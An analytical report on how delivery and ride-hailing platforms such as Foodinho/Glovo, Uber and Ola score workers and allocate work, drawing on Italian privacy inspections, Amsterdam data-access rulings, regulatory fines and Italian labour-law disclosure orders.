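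The no-show rule did less than Foodinho suggested to protect other couriers who wanted the slot. Couriers could cancel without penalty until one minute before the start, which left others almost no time to take their place. The rule did let couriers who fell ill avoid a penalty if they remembered to cancel.

Foodinho told the inspectors that it based a courier's score on the last 28 days on which they had used the platform, and that these didn't have to be consecutive. If so, a week off for medical treatment would not reduce the courier's delivery count, although it would if the score covered 28 calendar days. A disability that limited a courier to three hours a day would still reduce the count, because every short day would be included.

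Foodinho also said that handing back an order had no effect on the score. The formula may not have counted returned orders directly, but a courier who hands one back and waits ten minutes for the next is likely to finish the evening with fewer deliveries, and deliveries made up 45% of the score in Florence. Foodinho also acknowledged that it could withdraw guaranteed pay for a slot when a courier handed back orders. It said this protected the service and did not reduce anyone's opportunities to work.

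### Whether the score affected couriers' hours

Foodinho had argued in the Palermo court that few slots filled up, so booking late did little harm. Garante Privacy had better evidence on this than the court, because Foodinho had given it a table showing how full each slot was. Many slots were completely full, and Rome and Milan had full slots every day. The authority concluded that couriers with lower scores could not get into some shifts and so lost opportunities to work. It did not estimate the lost hours or pay.

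Foodinho said in 2019 that it kept part of each slot open to couriers with any score, to avoid penalising new couriers too much. This would have reduced the harm, but the company didn't say how large that part was. A low score would have been a nuisance if half of every slot was open to everyone, but it could have shut couriers out of most busy evenings if only 5% was.

Both decisions treated the excellence score as an automated decision with a significant effect on couriers. That supports the view that losing access to shifts can be serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. In 2021 Garante Privacy accepted that the automated decision-making was necessary for the couriers' contracts, but found that Foodinho had not provided the required safeguards, such as human review.

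Foodinho replied that people did intervene, and an expert report it commissioned found 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. Garante Privacy pointed out that these were changes to existing scores or to slots, not decisions about what score to give, and that the number was tiny for a company with thousands of couriers. Couriers could dispute customer feedback, but they couldn't see which customer or order it concerned, which made it very hard to explain, for example, that a restaurant had packed the soup badly.

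Foodinho told couriers in a 2024 notice that it had found no risk of discrimination because the inputs did not take account of traits such as sex, age or disability, even indirectly. The authority disagreed. It argued that customer feedback is inherently open to discriminatory effects because it depends on how customers perceive a courier, and that delivery counts could disadvantage couriers by age, sex or health. The objection to customer feedback matters because the unions in Palermo had not challenged customer ratings, which made up a third of the score in Florence. However, the authority based this objection on how the score works and did not support it by comparing scores between groups.

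### How Glovo assigned orders

Once couriers had booked a slot and checked in, a separate algorithm called Jarvis decided who received each order. Foodinho said in 2019 that it tended to choose the courier nearest the pickup point, with adjustments for the type of delivery and for parameters that Foodinho set. The company gave three accounts of the inputs over four years:

- In August 2019 it listed the courier's location, the pickup and delivery addresses, the order's specific requirements and other parameters, such as the type of vehicle.
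- In December 2022 it listed the courier's vehicle and location, the distance to the pickup point, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level.
- In July 2023 it added the maximum distance for each type of vehicle, other orders from the same shop, and how much cash the courier was carrying.

Most of these inputs are sensible to consider. For example, a courier whose phone is about to die may not be able to finish the delivery. None of the lists includes the excellence score, but the lists differ from one another and Foodinho presented the last one as examples, so the algorithm could still have used an input missing from a list.

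In the first investigation, the inspectors asked how Jarvis interacted with the excellence score, and Garante Privacy recorded that Foodinho did not fully explain this. Screenshots from 2019 also showed that the system held the number of slots each courier had booked, a record of past conduct, but they didn't show whether Jarvis used that number.

The 2021 decision also quotes a September 2020 ruling by Spain's Supreme Court against GlovoApp23. The Spanish judges found that the company stopped assigning orders to couriers who were not active in a slot they had reserved, unless they had a justified and documented reason. They also found that a lower score reduced a courier's chances of getting work later. The score could have had this effect through slots alone, without Jarvis using it. The inspections are therefore good evidence that the score affected which couriers were available to receive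 orders, but they do not establish whether it affected the choice between two available couriers.

Garante Privacy also examined order assignment at Deliveroo in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, issued on 22 July 2021. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the authority found that Deliveroo had not been transparent enough about its algorithms for assigning orders or booking shifts. Riders therefore had little way to check Deliveroo's claim in Bologna that its dispatch software ignored their statistics, though the lack of transparency doesn't disprove that claim.

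### The second rating in Glovo's app

Researchers can also find a score without any legal powers. Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori, of the research group Tracking Exposed, reverse engineered Glovo's courier app, which means that they worked out how it behaved without its developers' help. They reported an undisclosed rating that was separate from the excellence score, and location data leaving the phone. An analysis of this kind usually works as follows:

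1. The analyst installs the app on a phone they control, and a courier who has agreed to help logs in.
2. The analyst routes the phone's internet traffic through a computer that records it. Because the app encrypts its traffic, the analyst has to make the phone trust the computer's security certificate, and may have to modify the app if it refuses.
3. The analyst repeats the recording in known conditions, for example during a slot, after it ends, and with the app in the background.
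4. The analyst unpacks the app's code to see which outside companies' software it contains.
5. The analyst compares the recorded data with what the courier sees on the screen. A number that the phone receives but doesn't display may be a hidden score.

The last step can show that a score exists, but not that it determines who gets orders, because a server may send an app dozens of values that nobody has used for years. A company can also rank couriers on its own server with a score that it never sends to their phones, so finding no score in the traffic wouldn't prove that none exists.

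The July 2023 inspection covered many of the same topics, but the inspectors also had access to the server. They confirmed that the app and the server exchanged both the excellence score and a separate value called "rating". Foodinho's representatives first said they didn't know what the rating meant. The inspection record then describes it as a variable used in the excellence score. Finally, Foodinho explained that there were two different numbers.

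One number, stored in a database table called "courier_rating", was a value between 0 and 1 based on customer feedback. Foodinho said that Glovo used it in countries with its "flex" model, where the app tracks couriers when they are online instead of during booked slots. The system also calculated it for couriers in Italy, although Italy did not use that model. The server sent the other number to the app. Foodinho said this number was left over from an old version and had been fixed at 4.5 for every courier since 2021.

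| What the inspectors saw | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The app and server exchanged a "rating" as well as the excellence score | The rating was a separate piece of data | What the rating was for |
| The server returned a rating of 4.5 | Foodinho's account of a fixed value | Whether every courier had the same value |
| A database table held feedback-based ratings for couriers in Italy | Glovo was scoring Italian couriers a second time | Whether any allocation rule used these ratings |

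An outside analyst who saw 4.5 in a courier's app traffic could easily have mistaken it for that courier's personal grade. Comparing several accounts could have shown that the value was the same for everyone and so couldn't rank couriers. But the analyst would still have missed the more interesting number between 0 and 1 if it stayed in the database.

Garante Privacy's 2024 decision confirmed that a second rating existed, but not that it affected anyone's work. The regulator accepted that Glovo did not use the rating in Italy, but still found a breach of data protection law because Foodinho was processing courier data it didn't need and giving couriers a fixed, invented value. It also noted that Foodinho had learned of the rating only through the inspection. Foodinho removed the value on 10 January 2024.

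I think Foodinho's explanation is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The fixed value of 4.5 shows only what the server sent to the app, and the choice between couriers happens on the server. The company's first two answers also suggest that its representatives didn't know the system well. A better test would have compared couriers who were equally close to an order to see whether those with higher database ratings received more offers. The inspectors had half of the data for this, because they exported the ratings of couriers in Italy, but their record of the inspection doesn't describe such a test.

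The question became more important after Glovo introduced free log-in in Italy in May 2025, because free log-in resembles the flex model, and Foodinho said Glovo used the rating for that model. The inspections took place about two years earlier, so they cannot show whether Glovo has since started using the rating in Italy.

The inspectors found other dormant labels in the system's list of reasons for blocking or deactivating an account, including "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments". Foodinho said that it used neither in Italy and that they appeared because the whole Glovo group shared one platform. It removed them in February 2024, along with others such as "Long delivery time" and "Courier not moving". The explanation is plausible for a system used in many countries, but it also means that someone could have switched on a penalty for conduct that was already built in.

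### Where couriers' location data went

In 2019 the inspectors found that the system updated a courier's position about every 15 seconds. Foodinho said it stored the position only while an order was in progress, and it kept maps of the routes for about ten months.

Foodinho's privacy notice had told couriers that it could receive their location only during the hours when they were making deliveries. The 2023 inspection found much wider tracking. The app contained Google Maps, which collected couriers' positions on its own schedule, even when they were not active in a slot. Foodinho said it received this data but did not use it. It also admitted that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking. Garante Privacy concluded that the app tracked couriers' location in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when they had not opened it.

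The app also sent data to other companies. Braze, which sends messages to couriers, received their email address, phone number and ID. The data company mParticle received the ID, and Google's Firebase received the ID and details of the phone. Foodinho acknowledged that these companies' software inside the app could send them more data. The findings show that Foodinho held information about couriers' movements off duty, from which a company could infer a good deal about their availability or other jobs, though they don't show that location outside working hours affected allocation.

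### What the authority ordered

The 2021 decision fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) reports that the company had to check that its algorithms for booking slots and assigning orders did not discriminate. The law firm Willkie (2021) adds that Foodinho had to correct its privacy notices, specify how long it kept data and protect couriers' rights in automated decisions. The fine was far below the maximum, which *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* gives as €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

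Foodinho challenged the decision, and a Milan court annulled it in April 2022. The Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the original decision became final more than four years after the first inspection.

Deliveroo was fined €2.5 million and required to check periodically that its algorithms produced accurate results. These checks could be useful, but checking accuracy alone would not rule out discrimination.

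The authority issued its second Foodinho decision on 13 November 2024 and announced it on 22 November. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho for privacy violations* reports that the authority fined Foodinho €5 million and ordered it to stop using couriers' biometric data, such as face recognition data, and to stop sharing their location data. According to the University of Padua's Centro Diritti Umani, the authority later extended the deadline for deleting biometric data from 30 to 120 days and the deadline for the other changes from 60 to 150.

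### Inspection compared with outside observation

An inspector can see much more than an app analyst. Company records showed the full slots in Rome and Milan, the weights for Florence and the feedback-based ratings. An analyst with one courier's phone could not have measured how full every slot was, and could have inferred the weights only from many scores.

But inspectors need to know what to ask for. Foodinho's representatives could not at first explain a rating in their own company's data, so a general request for "all scores" might well have missed it. App analysts don't need the company to understand its system or to cooperate. They can also test the app on an ordinary working day, without warning, and repeat the test after each update.

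Inspectors are also slower than app analysts. The authority took almost two years to go from the first inspection to a decision, and about as long for the second. The Florence weights were more than a year and a half old by the time it published them. An analyst can publish within weeks, but a single app update can make the findings out of date just as quickly.

The two methods work best together. An analyst can record the name of an unexplained field, the date and the app version, and an inspector can then ask for the matching database table and the code that reads it. The code matters most for allocation because a rating can't directly affect who gets an order unless the program that ranks couriers reads it, whatever the field's name suggests. If the program does read it, the inspector can change one courier's rating in a test copy of the system and see whether a different courier gets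 the order.

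## What drivers obtained by suing for their data

The GDPR entitles drivers to copies of their own data, and they can sue a company that withholds them. In 2020 a group of British drivers and one driver in Portugal began suing Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company whose parent is based in Bangalore. Their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), supported the lawsuits, as did Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber and Ola both had Dutch companies that shared responsibility for the data. Ola's *Privacy Notice for Drivers* (2021), for example, names its British and Dutch companies as joint controllers.

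The drivers asked for their records and for an explanation of the software that used them. They won much of the records in 2021, but a court did not order most of the explanations until 2023.

### The first rulings, in March 2021

Ola argued that its drivers were abusing the right of access because they and their union also wanted evidence for disputes about employment status. As UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* explains, Amsterdam's district court disagreed, holding that people don't have to give a reason for requesting their own data and that having another motive doesn't make the request abusive. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus could weaken this protection.

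The court still refused the request for all personal data, which it considered too general. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, it also refused access to the drivers' GPS data and their histories of accepted and cancelled bookings, because the drivers hadn't made clear that this data wasn't already available in the Ola app. Acceptances and cancellations are the most likely inputs to a behavioural score, so drivers who wanted to check a score would first have had to copy these records out of the app.

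Ola had to release the data behind several other systems within two months, including its "fraud probability score". The court found that Ola used personal data to build a risk profile that predicted drivers' behaviour and reliability. According to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), the drivers had alleged that Ola kept this score secret and never explained how it calculated the score or how the score affected their earnings. Ola also had to release anonymised customer ratings and the data it used in Guardian, its system for detecting irregularities.

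The court ordered Ola to explain the logic of only one process, the fully automated deduction of money from drivers' earnings for trips its software marked as invalid. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, report that Ola had to disclose the main criteria for these deductions and the role each one played. To their knowledge, no court in Europe had previously recognised such a right to an explanation. The ruling on automation covered only the deductions, although *Data Justice Stories* credits the drivers with proving that Ola had fully automated work allocation and dismissal.

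Drivers did worse in their case against Uber over its version of batch matching, which De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* calls "batched matching". The court held that the drivers hadn't adequately explained why this affected them significantly. Uber told the *Financial Times* that the court had confirmed its dispatch system wasn't automated decision-making. That was true only in the narrow sense of Article 22, which also requires a significant effect; the court didn't find that people were choosing the matches.

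In a separate case about closed accounts, Uber said its Operational Risk team decided to close the accounts after receiving a fraud signal from the software. The drivers didn't contest this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, so the court rejected their claim to an explanation without examining what the team did.

ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* complained that the court had put too much of the burden of proof on workers. I think the complaint is justified for allocation, because drivers had to show that the matching system affected them significantly before they could get the information that would reveal its effect. The court also, sensibly, let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers, but this makes it harder for drivers to check fares or test whether trips go to the nearest car.

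### Ola's earnings profile

Ola's earnings profile, which UK Human Rights Blog says "influences work allocation", is the closest thing in these cases to a hidden score in task allocation. The district court found that Ola was profiling drivers within the meaning of the GDPR because it was evaluating their professional performance. Ola therefore had to release the personal data it had used and tell the drivers which segments it had placed them in, so they could check whether the information was correct.

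A driver's segment would be useful to know, but it doesn't show how Ola used it. A company could send more trips to high earners because it expects them to complete more, or to low earners because it fears they will leave. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that Ola used its scores and profiles in automated decisions about work and pay rates. (The headline is wrong, since these cases were about data and didn't decide whether the drivers were employees.) So a driver would also need to know in which direction and how strongly the profile influenced each decision.

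It also matters whether a profile uses weekly or hourly earnings. In a hypothetical example, two drivers both earn £14 an hour. One works 45 hours a week and earns £630, while the other looks after a parent, works 15 hours and earns £210. A profile based on weekly earnings would put them in different segments, but one based on hourly earnings would put them in the same one. If the company favours high earners and uses weekly figures, the profile becomes a proxy for care duties. It could also reinforce itself, because drivers in the lower segment would get fewer offers, earn less and so stay there.

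The 2021 ruling let drivers check the data but not the rule applied to it. The court accepted that the earnings profile and the system for assigning trips had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but held that the drivers hadn't proved the effect was significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It also considered that Ola had said enough about matching in a document called "How we process your data".

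### How the appeal changed the result

On 4 April 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases and granted most of what the drivers asked for. Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the court refused one driver's request.

The main change was in how the court judged significance. It reasoned that Uber applied its pricing system to every passenger a driver carried, so drivers faced successive decisions that together determined their income. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's conclusion that the system, "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent". For example, a formula that costs a driver 50p a trip would cost £1,920 a year at 80 trips a week for 48 weeks, though nobody would call any one of those decisions significant.

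The same reasoning applies to allocation, where each missed offer may be worth only a few pounds. It also strengthens the argument that repeatedly losing good hours is a significant effect.

The table shows what the companies had to explain under the Ola judgment (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804) and the Uber judgment on matching, pricing and ratings (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). It draws on TaxiPoint's report and WageIndicator's *April 2023* summaries.

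| System | What it does | What the company had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ola's fraud probability score | Predicts drivers' behaviour and reliability | Its use in automated decisions about work and fares |
| Ola's earnings profile | Sorts drivers into segments | Its use in automated decisions about work and fares |
| Uber's batched matching | Pairs groups of nearby drivers and passengers | How automation and profiling affect who gets work |
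| Uber's upfront pricing | Fixes the price before each trip | How it uses drivers' data and profiles to set pay |
| Uber's average ratings | Combine customers' ratings of a driver | How Uber arrives at the average |

WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case quotes a privacy policy before the court that acknowledged automated decisions and profiling without human intervention, although the summary attributes the policy to Uber. Such a general admission helps a driver establish that software makes decisions, but it doesn't identify which score affects which decision.

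The appeal court also found that Uber profiled drivers to analyse or predict their "job performance, reliability and behaviour". It ordered Uber to disclose its internal driver profiles and the performance-related tags attached to them. A tag that only staff can see could easily work as a hidden score. But the order doesn't establish that the dispatch software uses the tags, and a company could keep such tags only for handling complaints.

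Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, interpreted the judgments as covering ride assignment, prices, ratings, fraud scores and deactivations. He represented one side, but the orders broadly support his interpretation. Allocation itself can therefore be an automated decision under Article 22, even if no driver loses their account.

### Human review that was mostly symbolic

In the judgment on deactivations, 2023:796, the court examined the human review that the drivers had not contested in 2021. Uber said that one or more people on its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case manually. Fountain Court (2023) reports that the court considered this little more than "a purely symbolic act". Jacob Turner, a barrister at those chambers, assisted the drivers' lawyer.

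The court's reasons were that Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and that nobody had given the drivers a hearing. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, there were also no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision. The same checks would be reasonable for any score. If reviewers see 1,000 flagged accounts and confirm 998 of them without speaking to anyone, the software is probably making the decision.

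Uber said that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. That may fairly describe the deactivation case, but it is much less convincing for matching and pricing, because those systems apply to every driver who uses the app.

The court held that the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš criticises this reading. The provision requires companies to explain the logic "at least in those cases", which could mean that fully automated decisions are only the minimum they must explain. Austria's data protection authority had already granted a request for an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated in 2020.

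Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a competent human reviewer might no longer have to explain its score, even if the score strongly influences the reviewer. This is a serious gap for deactivations. It matters less for dispatch, because no one can meaningfully review thousands of matches while passengers wait. Booking priority falls in between, since a manager could review a weekly ranking but would probably check only a few unusual cases.

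### Why the trade-secret defence failed

Uber and Ola both argued that explaining their software would expose trade secrets. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request if the refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights and freedoms of others. The appeal court found that withholding everything was neither. According to Metikoš, the court reasoned that the companies could protect their secrets well enough by giving partial information.

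The companies only had to disclose the factors the software considered and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Foodinho's excellence score shows roughly what this could look like. Couriers in Florence who know that deliveries counted for 45% and no-shows for 5% can see what matters most, but a competitor couldn't rebuild Foodinho's software from those percentages.

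The defence therefore failed largely because the companies' claims were too broad. A narrower claim could succeed, particularly for fraud detection. For example, Ola might tell drivers that it looks for repeated trips with the same passenger without revealing how many trips trigger an alert. The platforms also argued that explaining fraud allegations would undermine their security. That is a reasonable concern about exact thresholds, but it doesn't justify hiding from drivers that the fraud score exists or that it affects the work they are offered.

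### What the EU's credit-score rulings imply for a work score

The Court of Justice of the EU has since issued two rulings on credit scores that bear on the same questions. In the SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, it held that producing a decisive score counts as an automated decision. That case concerned a score that a credit agency sends to a third party, as EPIC's *Top EU court rules against use of automated decision making algorithms* (2023) notes. A platform usually calculates a score and acts on it itself, so it has an even weaker argument that someone else makes the decision.

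It is harder to say when a work score plays a determining role. A booking rank that determines who sees the calendar first is quite similar to a credit score that banks nearly always follow. But a score in a dispatch formula may be only one of a dozen inputs, and may determine many offers in one district and few in another.

The Amsterdam appeal gives drivers a way to avoid having to prove that one score determines the result. If dispatch as a whole is an automated decision with significant effects, they can ask for an explanation of the system, and the company then has to say whether a score is among the factors.

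The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came on 27 February 2025 and supports the Amsterdam court's refusal to accept trade secrecy as a blanket excuse. Austria had a rule that generally excluded access to data where access would endanger a trade secret. Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* explains that the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a regulator or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A platform could still withhold some details, but only if the regulator or court agreed.

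Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* sums up the duty as explaining which data a company used and how. That is simple enough for a single phone contract, but a driver may be a candidate for hundreds of trips a week, and an explanation of each one would be unreadable. It would be more useful for the company to rerun a month of past matches with the driver in a neutral earnings segment and report how many offers changed. Two changed offers in 900 would mean the profile hardly mattered, while 200 would give the driver good reason to challenge it.

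The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, but Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes it as narrower than the one in the GDPR. Under the AI Act, a company must explain its AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, argue that this right leaves many legal questions unanswered. For now, drivers will probably learn more about a score through the GDPR.

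### What the drivers received

Winning a court order for an explanation doesn't guarantee getting one. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case had already obtained an order for meaningful information, and her dispute reached the Court of Justice of the EU because she was trying to enforce it, according to the text of the judgment on Open Casebook. The Uber drivers had similar trouble.

In the case about matching, pricing and ratings, the appeal court gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision in the case of two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, who had lost their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 for each further day. At that daily rate, the total corresponds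 to 146 days.

*Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023) quotes a statement in which Ekker called it "highly objectionable" that Uber had so far refused to comply. Uber maintained that trained staff had reviewed the accounts and that the court had confirmed this. The penalties were large for a delay affecting two people, but small for a company of Uber's size.

A table of lawsuits in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) codes the 2021 Uber and Ola cases as "full" access and the 2023 appeal as "partial". "Full" is too generous, because the 2021 rulings refused drivers their acceptance histories and most of the explanations they wanted. The appeal won them considerably more on paper, but "partial" is a fair label given what happened afterwards.

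Even drivers who get their files can struggle to use them. More than 170 French drivers complained about Uber to a human rights organisation, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €10 million in December 2023. According to the authority's announcement, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, Uber had answered access requests with files in which the data was not always clearly arranged, which made it difficult to interpret. A driver could therefore receive thousands of rows without knowing which column was a score.

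In 2021 the district court refused the drivers' request for a specific file format, but on appeal the court held that a PDF doesn't count as structured, machine-readable data. The format matters because PDFs from many drivers are difficult to combine, and researchers need combined records for work such as *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an Oxford analysis of Uber drivers' data.

The drivers have established a right to much more data than they are known to have received. The cases provide good evidence that Ola had a fraud score and an earnings profile, and that the profile influenced work allocation. They haven't produced a public formula, or a measurement of how many trips either one moved between drivers.

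### From a data request to an €825 million fine

Data requests can also have results outside court. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, suspected that drivers who rejected too many rides got fewer offers. He told Swissinfo (*Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*) that Uber refused or only partly met his requests for his data. After losing his account, he went to the French data protection authority and worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva group that helps platform workers use their data rights.

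Those efforts eventually led to a Dutch investigation, according to a Reuters report published on Euronext as *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. It found that Uber had automatically blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some for persistently low ratings. The authority also said that Uber didn't sufficiently inform drivers about this, in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

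Some of the fraud flags were judgements about behaviour. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the software flagged some drivers for taking unnecessary detours and others for accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Software can record a detour or an uncompleted trip, but it has to infer what the driver intended. A driver who accepts a trip and then gets a call from their child's school may look much like one who never meant to go.

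Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This figure helps indicate the scale of permanent deactivations, but it leaves out temporary blocks and drivers flagged for fraud. A blocked driver can't receive any offers, so even a brief suspension affects allocation.

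The authority concluded that a customer rating could determine whether a driver had access to the app and could work at all. Its findings are weaker evidence about dispatch. They don't show that a driver with 4.7 stars received fewer offers than one with 4.9, which was closer to Ben Ali's original concern.

### The collective action of September 2026

Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation linked to the earlier lawsuits, has now asked the Amsterdam district court to rule directly on Uber's pay and allocation systems. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the foundation filed the case for drivers in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. It wants compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm.

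The foundation alleges that dynamic pay and work allocation are automated decisions that breach Article 22. Under dynamic pay, Uber sets the pay for each trip in real time, where it once used fixed rates for time and distance. The foundation says allocation has also changed, from fairly simple matching by location and arrival time to an increasingly complex algorithm. It also challenges Uber's use of drivers' data to develop AI systems and the transfer of their data outside the EU.

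On its website, *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the foundation goes further, alleging that Uber trained its algorithm on drivers' historical data to allocate work and set pay in a way that maximises profit. If true, this would be a clear case of drift from the stated aim, because Uber says on its help page that it matches riders and drivers to reduce the average wait. However, training on historical data doesn't necessarily mean scoring individuals. A model could use millions of past trips to predict traffic and demand without using the record of the driver being matched.

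The foundation commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. The figures are averages for drivers whom dynamic pay affected.

| Country | Loss of income per year | Fall in hourly pay, in real terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since 2021 | £5,300 | £3.44 |
| Netherlands, since 2022 | €7,500 | €7.15 |

If both columns are on the same basis, the British figures imply about 1,540 hours a year (roughly 30 a week) and the Dutch figures about 1,050 (roughly 20 a week). Those hours are plausible for a group that includes many part-time drivers. But a fall in real hourly pay also reflects inflation. To attribute the whole loss to dynamic pay, the court would need a credible estimate of what drivers would have earned under the old rates, with the same prices, demand and number of competing drivers.

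Oxera estimated the damage from dynamic pay. Its figures don't show how much income drivers lost because Uber offered trips to someone else, or whether a behavioural score was the reason. The allocation claim will probably need different evidence, such as the matching system's inputs and weights, or a test that changes a driver's record and reruns past matches.

The litigation funder Innsworth Capital is paying for the case and could receive up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members, if the foundation can't recover the fee from Uber. The foundation invites anyone who has driven for Uber since November 2020 in about 30 European countries to join, so the group could grow beyond the seven countries in the original filing. PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate class action.

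## What platforms must disclose under labour law

Labour law can require platforms to disclose how their software works without waiting for each worker to ask. Drivers who sued under the GDPR had to request their own data individually, and some waited years for an answer. Under Italy's 2022 transparency decree, platforms must explain their software before a courier starts work, and unions can demand the same explanation for a whole workforce. The EU's Platform Work Directive imposes similar duties, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026.

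### Six things an Italian platform must explain

Legislative Decree 104/2022 added an Article 1-bis to an older law on what employers must tell their staff. In its original form, the article applied to any automated system that provides relevant "indications" for hiring people, assigning their tasks, evaluating them or ending their contracts. A score counted even if it only advised a manager. In an order against Uber Eats, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) set out the six kinds of information that a company owes:

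- the aspects of the working relationship that the system affects
- the system's purposes
- its logic and how it works
- the categories of data and main parameters behind it, including how it evaluates performance
- the checks on automated decisions, any process for correcting them, and who is responsible for quality
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, how the company measures them, and whether those measures could discriminate

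Workplace representatives and the most representative unions can also request all of this. The last item requires much more than a GDPR access request does, because the company must address possible discrimination, not just hand over one person's record.

Less than a year later, the government narrowed the duty with Decree-law 48 of 4 May 2023, which it presented as a simplification for employers. The decree limited Article 1-bis to "fully automated" systems and exempted those protected by industrial or commercial secrecy. A platform could now argue that it did not have to explain a weekly ranking because a manager looked it over first. The Amsterdam appeal court's reading of the GDPR leaves a similar gap.

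### Uber Eats and the "other factors"

On 22 December 2022, CGIL's branches in Palermo asked Uber Eats for the Article 1-bis information. Uber Eats replied only that the legal conditions for the duty to disclose it weren't met. The unions sued under a fast-track procedure for challenging anti-union conduct, and Judge Santina Bruno ruled on 31 March 2023, before the amendment.

Uber Eats argued that this procedure applied only to employers and that its riders were self-employed. Bruno agreed that they weren't employees. But Uber Eats decided how they worked, and Italian law extends employees' protections to people in that position. Uber Eats also said it had already informed the riders. Bruno held that this was irrelevant because the union has its own right to the information.

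Bruno found that the Uber Eats app used location to pick a rider near the restaurant, taking account of how long the food would take, which is how dispatch is usually described. The order also covers Uber Eats's contract terms, which allowed the company to match riders by availability, proximity, preferences and "other factors", such as a rider's likelihood of accepting a trip given their previous behaviour. That is an acceptance probability like the one in the Lyft simulations, and Bruno classed it as profiling. Uber Eats didn't specify the remaining factors.

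The terms show that Uber Eats reserved the right to use riders' records in dispatch, which is more than the inspectors established about Glovo. They don't show how often Uber Eats used them or how much difference this made.

Bruno listed several other gaps. Riders needed a minimum average rating to use the app, but Uber Eats could change the minimum at its sole discretion and hadn't disclosed how it set it. It also hadn't explained what checks applied when it promoted riders or deactivated them for refusals, cancellations or bad feedback. The judge ordered Uber Eats to give the union Filcams CGIL everything Article 1-bis required, but rejected the unions' separate claims about their workplace and safety representatives. Uber Eats left Italy later in 2023, so the unions had little time to use the order.

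### Why Foodinho's answers were too vague

The Palermo unions wrote to Foodinho on the same day they wrote to Uber Eats, and the Turin unions wrote to Foodinho on 20 April 2023. Unlike Uber Eats, Foodinho supplied some information. NIdiL CGIL, whose local branches were parties to these cases, summarises the orders that followed.

| Order | The company's first answer | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
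| Palermo, 31 March 2023 | Uber Eats denied that the duty applied | All the information in Article 1-bis |
| Palermo, 20 June 2023 | Foodinho gave partial information | Within 15 days: the criteria for assigning orders, scoring and disconnecting couriers; the main parameters with their weight and interaction; correction procedures; accuracy; possible discriminatory effects |
| Turin, 5 August 2023 | Foodinho gave general and incomplete documents | All the information in Article 1-bis, and publication of the ruling on the courier pages of its website for 15 days |

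In the Turin case, the excellence score was described as taking account of couriers' actual willingness to use the platform, according to the case note *L'informativa sulla trasparenza algoritmica* (2023). This description was vague enough to fit almost any formula, and a courier reading it could not have guessed that the score rewarded weekend dinner shifts or counted deliveries over 28 days.

Foodinho's system also had to meet the narrower test that now applied. Judge Sonia Salvatori defined a fully automated system as one that makes decisions without requiring human intervention. She found that Foodinho used the score to profile couriers and predict their performance and reliability, and then made decisions automatically on that basis. She considered Foodinho an employer that managed its couriers by algorithm, and rejected its claim to be an intermediary between customers, shops and couriers.

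The amendment therefore weakened the disclosure duty less than it might have, at least where a score opened a booking calendar without anyone's approval. A platform with a more active human reviewer would have a better chance of avoiding the duty.

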